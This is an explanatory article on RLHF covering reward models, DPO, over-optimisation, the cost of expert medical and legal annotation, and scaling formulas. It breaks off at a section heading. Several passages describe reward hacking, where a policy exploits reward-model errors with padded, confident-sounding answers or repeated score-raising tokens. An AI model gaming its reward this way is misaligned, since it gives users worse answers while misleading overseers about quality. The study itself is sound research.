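# Reward hacking and over-optimisation in RLHF: why reward models are fragile and preference training is hard to use in specialised fields

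## How does RLHF turn human comparisons into a trained model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text from the internet, which is a different skill from answering questions well, and nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. RLHF instead uses a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and adjusts the language model until its answers score well on the second model. Researchers first used the approach on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 across a wide range of written requests and called the resulting models InstructGPT.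 Their labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### From comparisons to a score

The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. This produces a usable assistant, but demonstrations are slow to write, and qualities such as tone or caution have no single correct example to copy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method's statistics, points out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So the next step is to collect comparisons. The supervised model produces two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having each annotator rank four to nine answers,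 which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

The comparisons train the reward model. Engineers usually build it from a language model by removing the final layer, which predicts the next word, and putting in its place a layer that outputs one number. The reward model takes in a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The annotators, though, never gave any scores, only choices, so training needs a rule that links the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

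$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The rule deals in probabilities because annotators disagree; the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For a pair in which the annotator preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, that means minimising the loss

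$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, and the loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the predicted probability of that choice would have been only 0.31, and the loss about 1.17. Each training step moves the two scores to lower the loss, and moves them further when the prediction was worse.

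Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the annotator's choice exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.4, and adding a different constant for each prompt would not change any prediction. The scores therefore have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set one by hand, shifting the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, reports one reward model's scores on several public collections of comparisons. Rejected answers averaged 12.1 in one collection, while preferred answers averaged −4.2 in another. This does not show that the rejected answers were better, because a reward model trained this way only ranks answers to the same prompt. It has no built-in threshold for an answer that is good enough, so even when both answers in a pair are dangerous,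 one of them still ranks higher.

### From a score to a new policy

The last step trains the language model, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. A frozen copy from before preference training serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The trainer draws a prompt, the policy produces an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm then raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Many newer recipes, including Rufus-Air, use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to one prompt and compares each with the rest of the group.

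Chasing the score alone goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only for answers fairly similar to those it was trained on. The standard objective therefore has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. Maximising this term alone would put all the probability on the single highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The second term subtracts a penalty for drift from the reference model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers, in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different. The penalty keeps the policy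 near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in its output. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the average score must rise to offset each extra nat of divergence. Some researchers instead set a fixed limit on the divergence, called a KL budget.

This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

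where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. A line of algebra turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$ itself. In words, the ideal result of RLHF is the reference model with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

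If the reference model produces the two earlier answers, with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, equally often, then with $\beta = 1$ the better-scoring answer becomes about 2.2 times as likely as the other, and with $\beta = 0.1$ nearly 3,000 times as likely. The reward model's errors go into the same exponent, so at $\beta = 0.1$ an answer overrated by one point gets a weight about 22,000 times too large. When the reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to produce, the weights are nearly equal and training has little signal for favouring one answer over another. The spread of those scores is called the reward variance.

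Practitioners approximate the solution with reinforcement learning because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer and so cannot be computed for a real model. Best-of-n sampling is a cruder alternative that needs no further training. The policy produces $n$ answers, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the divergence from the original policy as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 nats for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Best-of-n still optimises against the reward model, so a larger $n$ makes it more likely that the winning answer is one the reward model has overrated.

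Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model altogether. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the equation for $\pi^*$ the other way round, so that the reward becomes $\beta \log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Because Bradley-Terry uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, that extra term cancels, and the awkward $Z(x)$ goes with it. Let $s(x,y)$ be $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the policy in training gives to an answer, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, in the same form as the reward model's loss but with $s$ in place of the score:

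$$-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)$$

Minimising the DPO loss makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the reference model, and the other one less likely. DPO removes the need for a separate reward model and a reinforcement-learning loop, but it still needs the same labelled pairs. It also makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption about how those pairs were produced, so errors in the comparisons pass directly into the policy. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas a reward model can score new answers as the policy changes. Chang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning over DPO for that reason.

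### Proxy reward, gold reward and the gap between them

Every version of RLHF aims to raise the gold reward but optimises a proxy for it. The gold reward is the true quality of an answer, which the annotators' choices are supposed to reflect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it as a reward that is never observed. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, which can be computed and maximised during training. Proxies vary in quality but are never perfect. InstructGPT's reward models, for example, predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group 69.6 per cent of the time. Since human labels are too expensive for measuring the gap between the two rewards at every stage of training, experimenters often use a large reward model in place of humans. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward,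 had it label pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxies on those labels, so they could measure both scores at any point.

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. Reward hacking is behaviour in which the policy earns a high proxy reward by exploiting an error in that reward, without doing what was wanted. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, gives as examples long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Many papers use the two terms interchangeably, but the distinction is useful because the gold reward can level off even when no one can identify an exploit in the answers.

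Formal definitions of reward hacking differ in how much they cover. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if there are any two policies that it ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other way. In its example, a robot cleans a house whose owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, so a proxy can be unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen. But the paper also proves that when all policies that choose actions at random, with any probabilities, are allowed, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. By this standard practically every useful reward model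 is hackable, which means that harm is possible but doesn't show how likely it is. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to practice. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one on the behaviour of some base policy, and counts it as hacking when a new policy does well on the proxy but not on the true reward.

That definition fits RLHF well, because the correlation holds on the old policy's answers and training then changes the answers. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons used answers from the supervised models, but the reward model had to score a policy that was moving away from them. Developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy and then train a new reward model. Ouyang and colleagues describe doing this in rounds, each of which requires more labelling. The problem is an example of Goodhart's law, named after a 1975 remark by the economist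 Charles Goodhart, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control.

Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may generalise perfectly well, in that it earns high scores on prompts it has never seen. The trouble, as Lambert puts it, is that the metric was never quite right. The practical difference is in how one finds out. Held-out examples expose overfitting, but held-out prompts scored by the same reward model will not expose over-optimisation, and one needs a different judge. (The two can be connected, since a reward model that has overfitted its comparisons gives the policy more errors to exploit.)

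### Where RLHF stands in 2026

RLHF is now one of several stages of post-training. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning against a learned judge, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer against a known result or runs a test. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), verifiable rewards have become the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents. Some teams skip preference training in their reinforcement-learning stage. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could check the answer to every prompt in its training set, so it did not need a reward model, which would have added noise. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers still rely heavily on RLHF to make assistants behave as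 people want, though they disclose little about how they use it.

Rufus-Air, for example, has eight training stages. RLHF comes last, after mathematics, coding and tool use, because a learned reward on open-ended answers is the easiest to game and a late stage limits the model's exposure to it. An earlier stage used a language model as judge, with a rubric (a written list of criteria for each answer), and Chang and colleagues saw no serious hacking there. The RLHF stage used an existing open reward model and no new human labels. It raised the model's win rate in creative writing, as judged by another language model, from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent. This stage worked on fairly simple conversational prompts. On a more varied and complex set, the reward model could not score answers reliably, and the trained model got worse at scientific reasoning and instruction following.

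That difficulty is greater in specialised fields such as medicine and law, where judging an answer takes training that ordinary annotators lack. Most people can tell which of two emails is more polite, but not which of two drug doses suits a patient with failing kidneys. Often no program can check the answer either. Liu and colleagues describe a version of Bradley-Terry that multiplies the score difference by a number for the annotator's reliability. With the earlier scores of 1.2 and 0.4, an annotator with a reliability of 1 picks the better answer 69 per cent of the time, while one with a reliability of 0.25 does so 55 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. This kind of noise averages out over enough comparisons. The problem is worse if annotators who cannot judge the medicine judge the prose instead, because more comparisons then only train the reward model to score prose more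 accurately.

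## Why does preference training need so much human annotation, and why is the expert kind harder to get?

A comparison carries at most one bit of information because it records only which of two answers an annotator preferred, not by how much or why. Disagreement between annotators reduces that further. If all of InstructGPT's labellers were equally likely to pick the truly better answer, and made their mistakes independently, their 73 per cent agreement would mean that each picked it about 84 per cent of the time. A label of that quality carries only about 0.36 of a bit. Ranking several answers at once helps less than the number of pairs suggests. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits, because many of the pairs follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In the dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) used, 26 per cent of annotations were ties, which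 contributed nothing because the training ignored them.

Many more labels are needed when annotators are unreliable. Let $k$ be an annotator's reliability, the multiplier on the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, and let $p$ be the probability that the annotator picks the better answer. The information each label gives about the gap between two scores is proportional to $k^2 p(1-p)$. For the earlier gap of 0.8, this quantity is 0.214 when $k$ is 1 and 0.0155 when $k$ is 0.25, so about 14 labels from the less reliable annotator give as much information as one from the more reliable annotator. An expert who charges five times as much may therefore be cheaper, even if the other annotator's errors are purely random.

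Labels also have to cover many subjects, because a comparison of two cover letters is almost no help in scoring advice about chest pain. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that as more people use language models, their prompts increasingly include topics that hired annotators may not know.

Preference labels also go out of date as the policy changes. If early comparisons train a policy to stop inventing citations, further comparisons between real and invented citations add little, while any new mistakes the policy has started to make have no labels yet. Meta dealt with this by collecting comparisons in weekly batches and using its latest model to generate the answers, as Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama 2*.

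### How many comparisons, and at what price?

InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million in total. For Llama 2, Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons and added public ones. Large developers now disclose little, so recent figures come mainly from open research, which tends to reuse public labels. The reward model in *RightDiff* (November 2026) used about 109,000 pairs from public collections. One of these collections pairs working programs with copies that had bugs deliberately added, so no human had to judge which was better.

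*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule of thumb of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs for a new reward model, with three annotators for each pair and a cost of $2 to $5 per comparison. That comes to $200,000 to $2.5 million, before counting the pairs that the developer throws away. The guide recommends discarding any pair on which fewer than 70 per cent of annotators agree. With three annotators, that means discarding every two-to-one split.

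*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 evaluators on two sets of 100 items and found that a simple verdict took 56 to 57 seconds on average. Explaining the verdict afterwards took about five more minutes, which is one reason developers usually collect only the verdict.

Experts take longer, though not always by much. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to judge AI-written legal work. They took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two answers and 4.73 minutes to score one answer with a rubric. Some of the speed of comparisons may come from shortcuts, such as favouring the longer answer. The study valued the time of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125 an hour and the time of lawyers at large American firms at $1,000 an hour. At the median pace, one vote is worth $4 or $32, and three votes on the same pair are worth $12 or $96. These are estimates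 of value, since many of the lawyers worked for free. The $4 figure falls within the guide's price range for ordinary comparisons, so a single expert vote isn't necessarily expensive. The cost grows when a developer needs several votes, reasons or a rubric.

Pay for experts also varies widely. *LexPilot* (2026) paid legal experts in China $15 an hour, about twice what it paid undergraduates. *KoBLEX* (2025) paid Korean legal experts about $30 an hour, roughly four times the country's minimum wage. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for labelling by oncologists.

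### What did 7,034 medical examples cost?

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how 111 physicians helped to build a set of 7,034 medical preference examples. The project began with 103,575 queries from public preference collections, each with a pair of answers. A language model, GPT-5.1, removed the non-medical queries, which left just under 7 per cent. Even large general collections thus contain few examples from any one specialised field.

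The original labels came from ordinary users, so three physicians independently relabelled each pair, and the majority choice became the clinical preference. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question. One physician reviewed the draft and suggested changes, and another audited the result. Unless both accepted the rubric, it went through another round. About 75 per cent of rubrics passed in the first round, 15 per cent in the second and 9 per cent in the third, an average of 1.34 rounds.

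Lyu and colleagues report 632.2 hours of work at $24 an hour, or $15,172.80. That is 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per example, and the average physician worked less than six hours. It is unclear whether the total includes the 21,102 preference labels, because the paper gives it right after describing rubric revision and refers to "these activities".

Two physicians handled each round of revision, for a total of about 18,850 reviews. If the reported hours cover both the labels and the reviews, each label or review took 57 seconds on average. Ordinary annotators give a simple verdict at that pace, but it is very quick for checking a list of medical criteria. At the lawyers' median pace, the labels alone would have taken 675 hours, more than the reported total. If the hours cover only the reviews, each review took about two minutes and the labels cost extra. The $2.16 figure is best read as a minimum.

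The total cost also depends on the hourly rate, which was low here. The table shows what the same 632.2 hours would cost at rates from other projects, and what 100,000 examples would cost at those rates and the same pace. Some of the rates are for lawyers, so they show the range of professional pay rather than what a physician would cost in a given country.

| Hourly rate | Source of the rate | Cost of 632.2 hours | Cost per example | Cost of 100,000 examples |
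|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | Legal experts in China, *LexPilot* | $9,483 | $1.35 | $135,000 |
| $24 | Physicians, Lyu and colleagues | $15,173 | $2.16 | $216,000 |
| $30 | Legal experts in Korea, *KoBLEX* | $18,966 | $2.70 | $270,000 |
| $125 | Lawyers recruited through a data company, Yang and colleagues | $79,025 | $11.23 | $1.1 million |
| Up to $500 | Oncologists, *Metric Match* | $316,100 | $44.94 | $4.5 million |
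| $1,000 | Lawyers at large firms, Yang and colleagues | $632,200 | $89.88 | $9.0 million |

The time each comparison takes can change the total cost as much as the hourly rate does. In *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), licensed physicians checked two answers to each question against a detailed rubric. Each pair took about 30 minutes, and each physician received $4 for it, or $8 an hour. At that pace, 7,034 examples would need 3,517 hours, and 100,000 would need 50,000 hours, which is about 28 years of full-time work for one physician. A large AI company could afford even the highest total in the table, but a hospital or a small firm usually could not, and both would have to find physicians with thousands of hours to spare. They would also have to redo some of the work for each new specialty, and whenever the policy's answers had changed enough to make the old labels uninformative.

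### Can developers reuse ordinary people's preferences?

The cheapest solution would be to use existing labels. The medical project allows a direct test of this, because its pairs have labels from both a user and three physicians. The physicians' choices matched the users' only 60 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

That figure needs a comparison with how often physicians match one another. All three agreed on 55.2 per cent of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. In a two-to-one split, one of the three possible pairings of physicians agrees, so any two physicians agreed about 70 per cent of the time. Lyu and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.47. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

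$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each annotator chose at random but picked each option as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. If annotators choose between two options equally often, $p_e$ is 0.5, so 70 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.40. The published value is a little higher, which would make sense if physicians could also record a tie, since a third option makes chance agreement less likely. Researchers usually call values in this range moderate agreement.

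So an ordinary user matches a physician 6 to 10 percentage points less often than another physician does. That difference is real, but much smaller than the gap between 60 per cent and perfect agreement. How much the user-physician difference limits the reuse of general preference data depends on its cause. More user labels would average out random mistakes, but not a real difference in preferences, such as users wanting reassurance where a physician wants a warning.

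Lyu and colleagues interpret the gap as a systematic difference between clinical and lay preferences. This is plausible, but one user label per pair is not enough to establish it. A better test would have several people from each group judge the same pairs and look for pairs where the users agree with each other but not with the experts. The dataset in *ResponseRank* has this structure, with two labels per comparison from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from crowdworkers. Until such a test shows that the errors are mostly random, it is safer to reuse the questions and answers and pay experts for new labels, as the medical project did.

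### What does an expert's label stand for?

Physicians in that project disagreed with one another about as often as InstructGPT's labellers did, and lawyers in the legal study disagreed at least as often. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2 per cent of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the answers, which lowers agreement. Expertise evidently does not eliminate disagreement, and whether a developer can average it out depends on what the labels are supposed to represent.

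*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under *extension*, annotators apply the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time to examine. InstructGPT mostly worked this way. Its developers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose labellers partly for agreeing with them. Under *evidence*, annotators help to establish something the developers do not already know, such as whether a dose is correct or what a community finds offensive. Under *authority*, annotators have a right to decide because they represent the people the model will affect. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a position on a political controversy.

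How a developer should choose and check annotators depends on their role. A developer using annotators to extend its own judgement can test them against its own answers and overrule them. A developer seeking evidence about medicine should hire medical experts, and can treat agreement among them as a sign of accuracy. If annotators have authority, the developer should choose a representative group and should not remove people for dissenting.

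For many medical questions, physicians' labels are evidence of which answer is correct, and majority voting works well. If each physician independently picks the better answer 82 per cent of the time, which would produce the 70 per cent agreement above, the majority of three is right about 91 per cent of the time. But this calculation assumes that one answer is objectively better.

In psychiatry, experts can disagree about what makes a good answer even when they share a rubric. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 AI-written answers on mental health. The intraclass correlation coefficient, which measures the reliability of their ratings, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. A value of 1 would mean that all the variation in ratings came from real differences between the answers. Disagreement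 was greatest on suicide and self-harm, and interviews showed that it came from different but coherent views of good care, including how directive a model should be. An average of those views might describe an approach to care that none of the three would endorse. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common this problem is, but more labels of the same kind wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

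Coyne recommends splitting an annotation into separate questions and handling each according to the kind of question it is. In medicine, a panel could decide by majority vote whether the dose is right, while the developer or the public decides how directive the model should be. The recommendation is sound, but it requires more work from experts, who must give several judgements instead of clicking once.

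Annotators can agree closely when the questions are specific. The physicians who took 30 minutes per pair reached a weighted kappa of 0.88, which counts near misses as partial agreement. They were checking answers against set criteria, so this figure measures how consistently they applied the rubric. They might still have disagreed about what belonged in it.

The right annotator also depends on the question. A cardiologist may be an excellent judge of answers about heart failure but only an ordinary judge of answers about skin cancer. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) model this by letting reliability vary with both the annotator and the question. They tested this with four simulated annotators on two simple control tasks. In one task, making a simulated figure walk, choosing an annotator at random for each comparison led to an average reward of 259, while choosing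 the most expert one led to 890.

The experiment gave the system perfect knowledge of who was expert in what, which no developer has. It still suggests that hiring experts achieves much less if questions go to experts in the wrong field. Some questions fall between specialties and have no reliable judge. A question about treating a patient with cancer, kidney failure and depression could easily be one of them.

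### Why is clinical data hard to share?

The most realistic medical examples come from patients' records and conversations, but privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe restrict their use. *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) explains that removing names does not fully solve the problem, because a language model may memorise an unusual combination of symptoms that could identify a patient. A developer therefore can't simply send hospital conversations to a labelling company, and may not be free to release a model trained on them. The physicians in the 7,034-example project avoided this problem by working on questions people had already asked public chatbots.

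Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a very small allowance. With $\varepsilon = 1$ that factor is 2.7, and with $\varepsilon = 7$ it is about 1,100, so smaller values protect patients much better. To provide this guarantee, developers limit how far each example can change the model during training and then add random noise. If supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and reinforcement learning all use the same conversations, their privacy losses add up.

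Bhujel applied privacy protection to all three stages and measured the loss in performance. On 500 biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, the original model scored 55 per cent, and RLHF without privacy protection raised this to 64 per cent. Protection removed this gain, leaving scores between 54 and 55 per cent. The protected models answered yes to nearly everything and got at most 13 per cent of the "no" questions right. A panel of language models nevertheless rated one protected model's answers higher for safety and empathy than those of an unprotected fine-tuned model. Attempts to detect which records had been in the training data did little better than chance even on the unprotected models, so the benefit of privacy protection was harder to see.

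The study also avoided paying clinicians for comparisons. It took each real physician's reply as the preferred answer and used a language model to write the rejected one as a non-expert would. This method can produce tens of thousands of pairs cheaply. But the reward model may partly learn to tell human writing from machine writing, because physicians wrote all the preferred answers and a language model wrote all the rejected ones.

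### Can targeted labelling cut the cost?

These calculations all assume that people must label every pair. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLTHF* that people need to label only the difficult ones. A language model first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then subtract the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the preferred one. A large positive difference means that the label fits a pattern found in many other pairs, while labels with a difference near or below zero do not fit such a pattern and are more likely to be wrong.

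The method automatically reverses the labels of the pairs with the most strongly negative differences, and people label the pairs that come next. A new reward model then trains on the human labels, each counted four times, and the machine labels that fitted the pattern best. The cycle repeats, with people labelling a small batch each time.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 161,000 pairs of chatbot answers and 93,000 pairs of summaries. GPT-4o's labels matched the reference labels for 74.7 per cent of the chatbot pairs and 78.8 per cent of the summary pairs. With human labels for about 9,700 of the chatbot pairs (6 per cent) and 6,500 of the summary pairs (7 per cent), the reward models reached 89.6 and 88.0 per cent. On the chatbot answers, each human label on a well-chosen pair improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a random pair. Policies trained on the results did slightly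 better than policies trained on the full set of human labels.

The saving is probably smaller than it looks, because the experiment recruited no new annotators. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the existing human labels, then reversed the labels it disagreed with, which were 25 per cent of those for the chatbot answers and 20 per cent of those for the summaries. They used the corrected labels as the human answers, both for training and for measuring success, because policies trained on them performed better. But the correction relied on every human label, and it removed much of the inconsistency that real annotators would have shown on the difficult pairs.

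Medicine would be a harder test than chat or summaries. The method depends on the language model understanding the task well enough to get the easy pairs right, and people check fewer than 0.1 per cent of the pairs that look safe. If the model has learned a common misconception about a drug, its wrong labels will be consistent with one another, so they will look safe and a physician will probably never see them. A developer could reduce this risk by having physicians check a larger random sample, but that would save less annotation.

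If the same percentages held in medicine, a collection of 100,000 pairs would need expert labels for 6,000 or 7,000 of them, about the number that the 111 physicians labelled. That would be affordable at most of the rates in the table. But these would be the most difficult pairs, which take longer to judge and which experts are least likely to agree on.

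## What happens to real quality when a model is optimised hard against a reward model?

As training raises the proxy reward, real quality usually improves at first, then levels off, and often falls with enough optimisation. The standard measurement of this pattern comes from Gao and colleagues, who used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, a stand-in for real quality.

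Their policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It produced pairs of answers, and the answer with the higher gold score always counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons without the noise of human labels. The researchers kept a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and, separately, reinforcement learning with PPO. To make scores comparable, they set the starting policy's average to zero and measured the gold reward in standard deviations.

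The proxy scores kept climbing, while the gold scores rose, peaked and declined. This smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts, and single prompts are often erratic. For example, one prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Out of 100, it scored an answer about a tornado highest (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and out of 30,000, one about a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). The gold reward model also scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", the riddle's usual answer, which suggests that gold scores don't always match what people want. Any such mismatch is a further source of over-optimisation, which this experiment could not measure.

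### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues related the gold reward to $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why the square root is a natural scale. A small change to the policy alters the average reward in proportion to the size of the change, but the KL divergence grows with the square of that size. Early in training, then, reward should rise roughly in proportion to $d$. Two formulas describe how the gold reward $R$ departs from that straight line:

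$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast quality improves at the start, and $b$ sets how quickly the gains erode. Both depend on the method and the reward model. (The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, $a - 2bd = 0$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$ and its height is $a^2/4b$. For reinforcement learning, $a - b\log d - b = 0$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and its height is $be^{a/b - 1}$.

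We can calculate the distance for best-of-$n$ without measuring it, because the formula given earlier depends only on $n$. To derive the formula, we rank all the answers the policy could give by proxy score and let $u$ be the probability that a random answer scores lower than a given one. For a single draw, $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, while for the best of $n$ draws it has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ over the winning answers. Since the average of $\log u$ for those answers is $-1/n$, this equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

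The table applies this formula to a best-of-n curve with the illustrative coefficients $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.15$.

| Answers drawn ($n$) | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.54 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.60 (peak) |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.40 |

The formula for the divergence assumes that the policy almost never repeats an answer. If the policy had only two equally likely answers, the true divergence could not exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ became. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) therefore proposes an estimate that accounts for the winning answer's probability under the original policy. The simple formula is close enough for long answers, which rarely repeat.

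For reinforcement learning, if $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the gold reward peaks at 0.74 when $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, or about 55 nats. It falls back to zero at $d = e^3 \approx 20$, or about 400 nats.

Whatever the coefficients, a best-of-n system that stops at half the peak's KL divergence keeps 91 per cent of the maximum gain, while one that goes to twice the peak's divergence keeps 83 per cent. The corresponding figures for reinforcement learning are 95 and 92 per cent. The difference grows with distance from the peak. At a quarter of the peak's divergence, best-of-n still has 75 per cent of the maximum gain, but at four times the peak's divergence it has none. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is should therefore stop early rather than late.

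Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Aouad and colleagues have since explained the rising part theoretically. They prove that if the true quality of the original model's answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy whose KL divergence from that model is at most $K$ nats can gain no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on average, however good its reward model. The maximum gain is therefore 2 standard deviations at 2 nats and 4 at 8 nats. Best-of-n with a perfect reward model comes close to this bound. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the bound for the same divergence is 3.44. The bound doesn't predict whether quality will decline, which depends on the proxy's errors.

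KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. It grows only with the logarithm of $n$ in best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. When they compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the gold-reward curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

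### Does a larger reward model or a larger policy change the peak?

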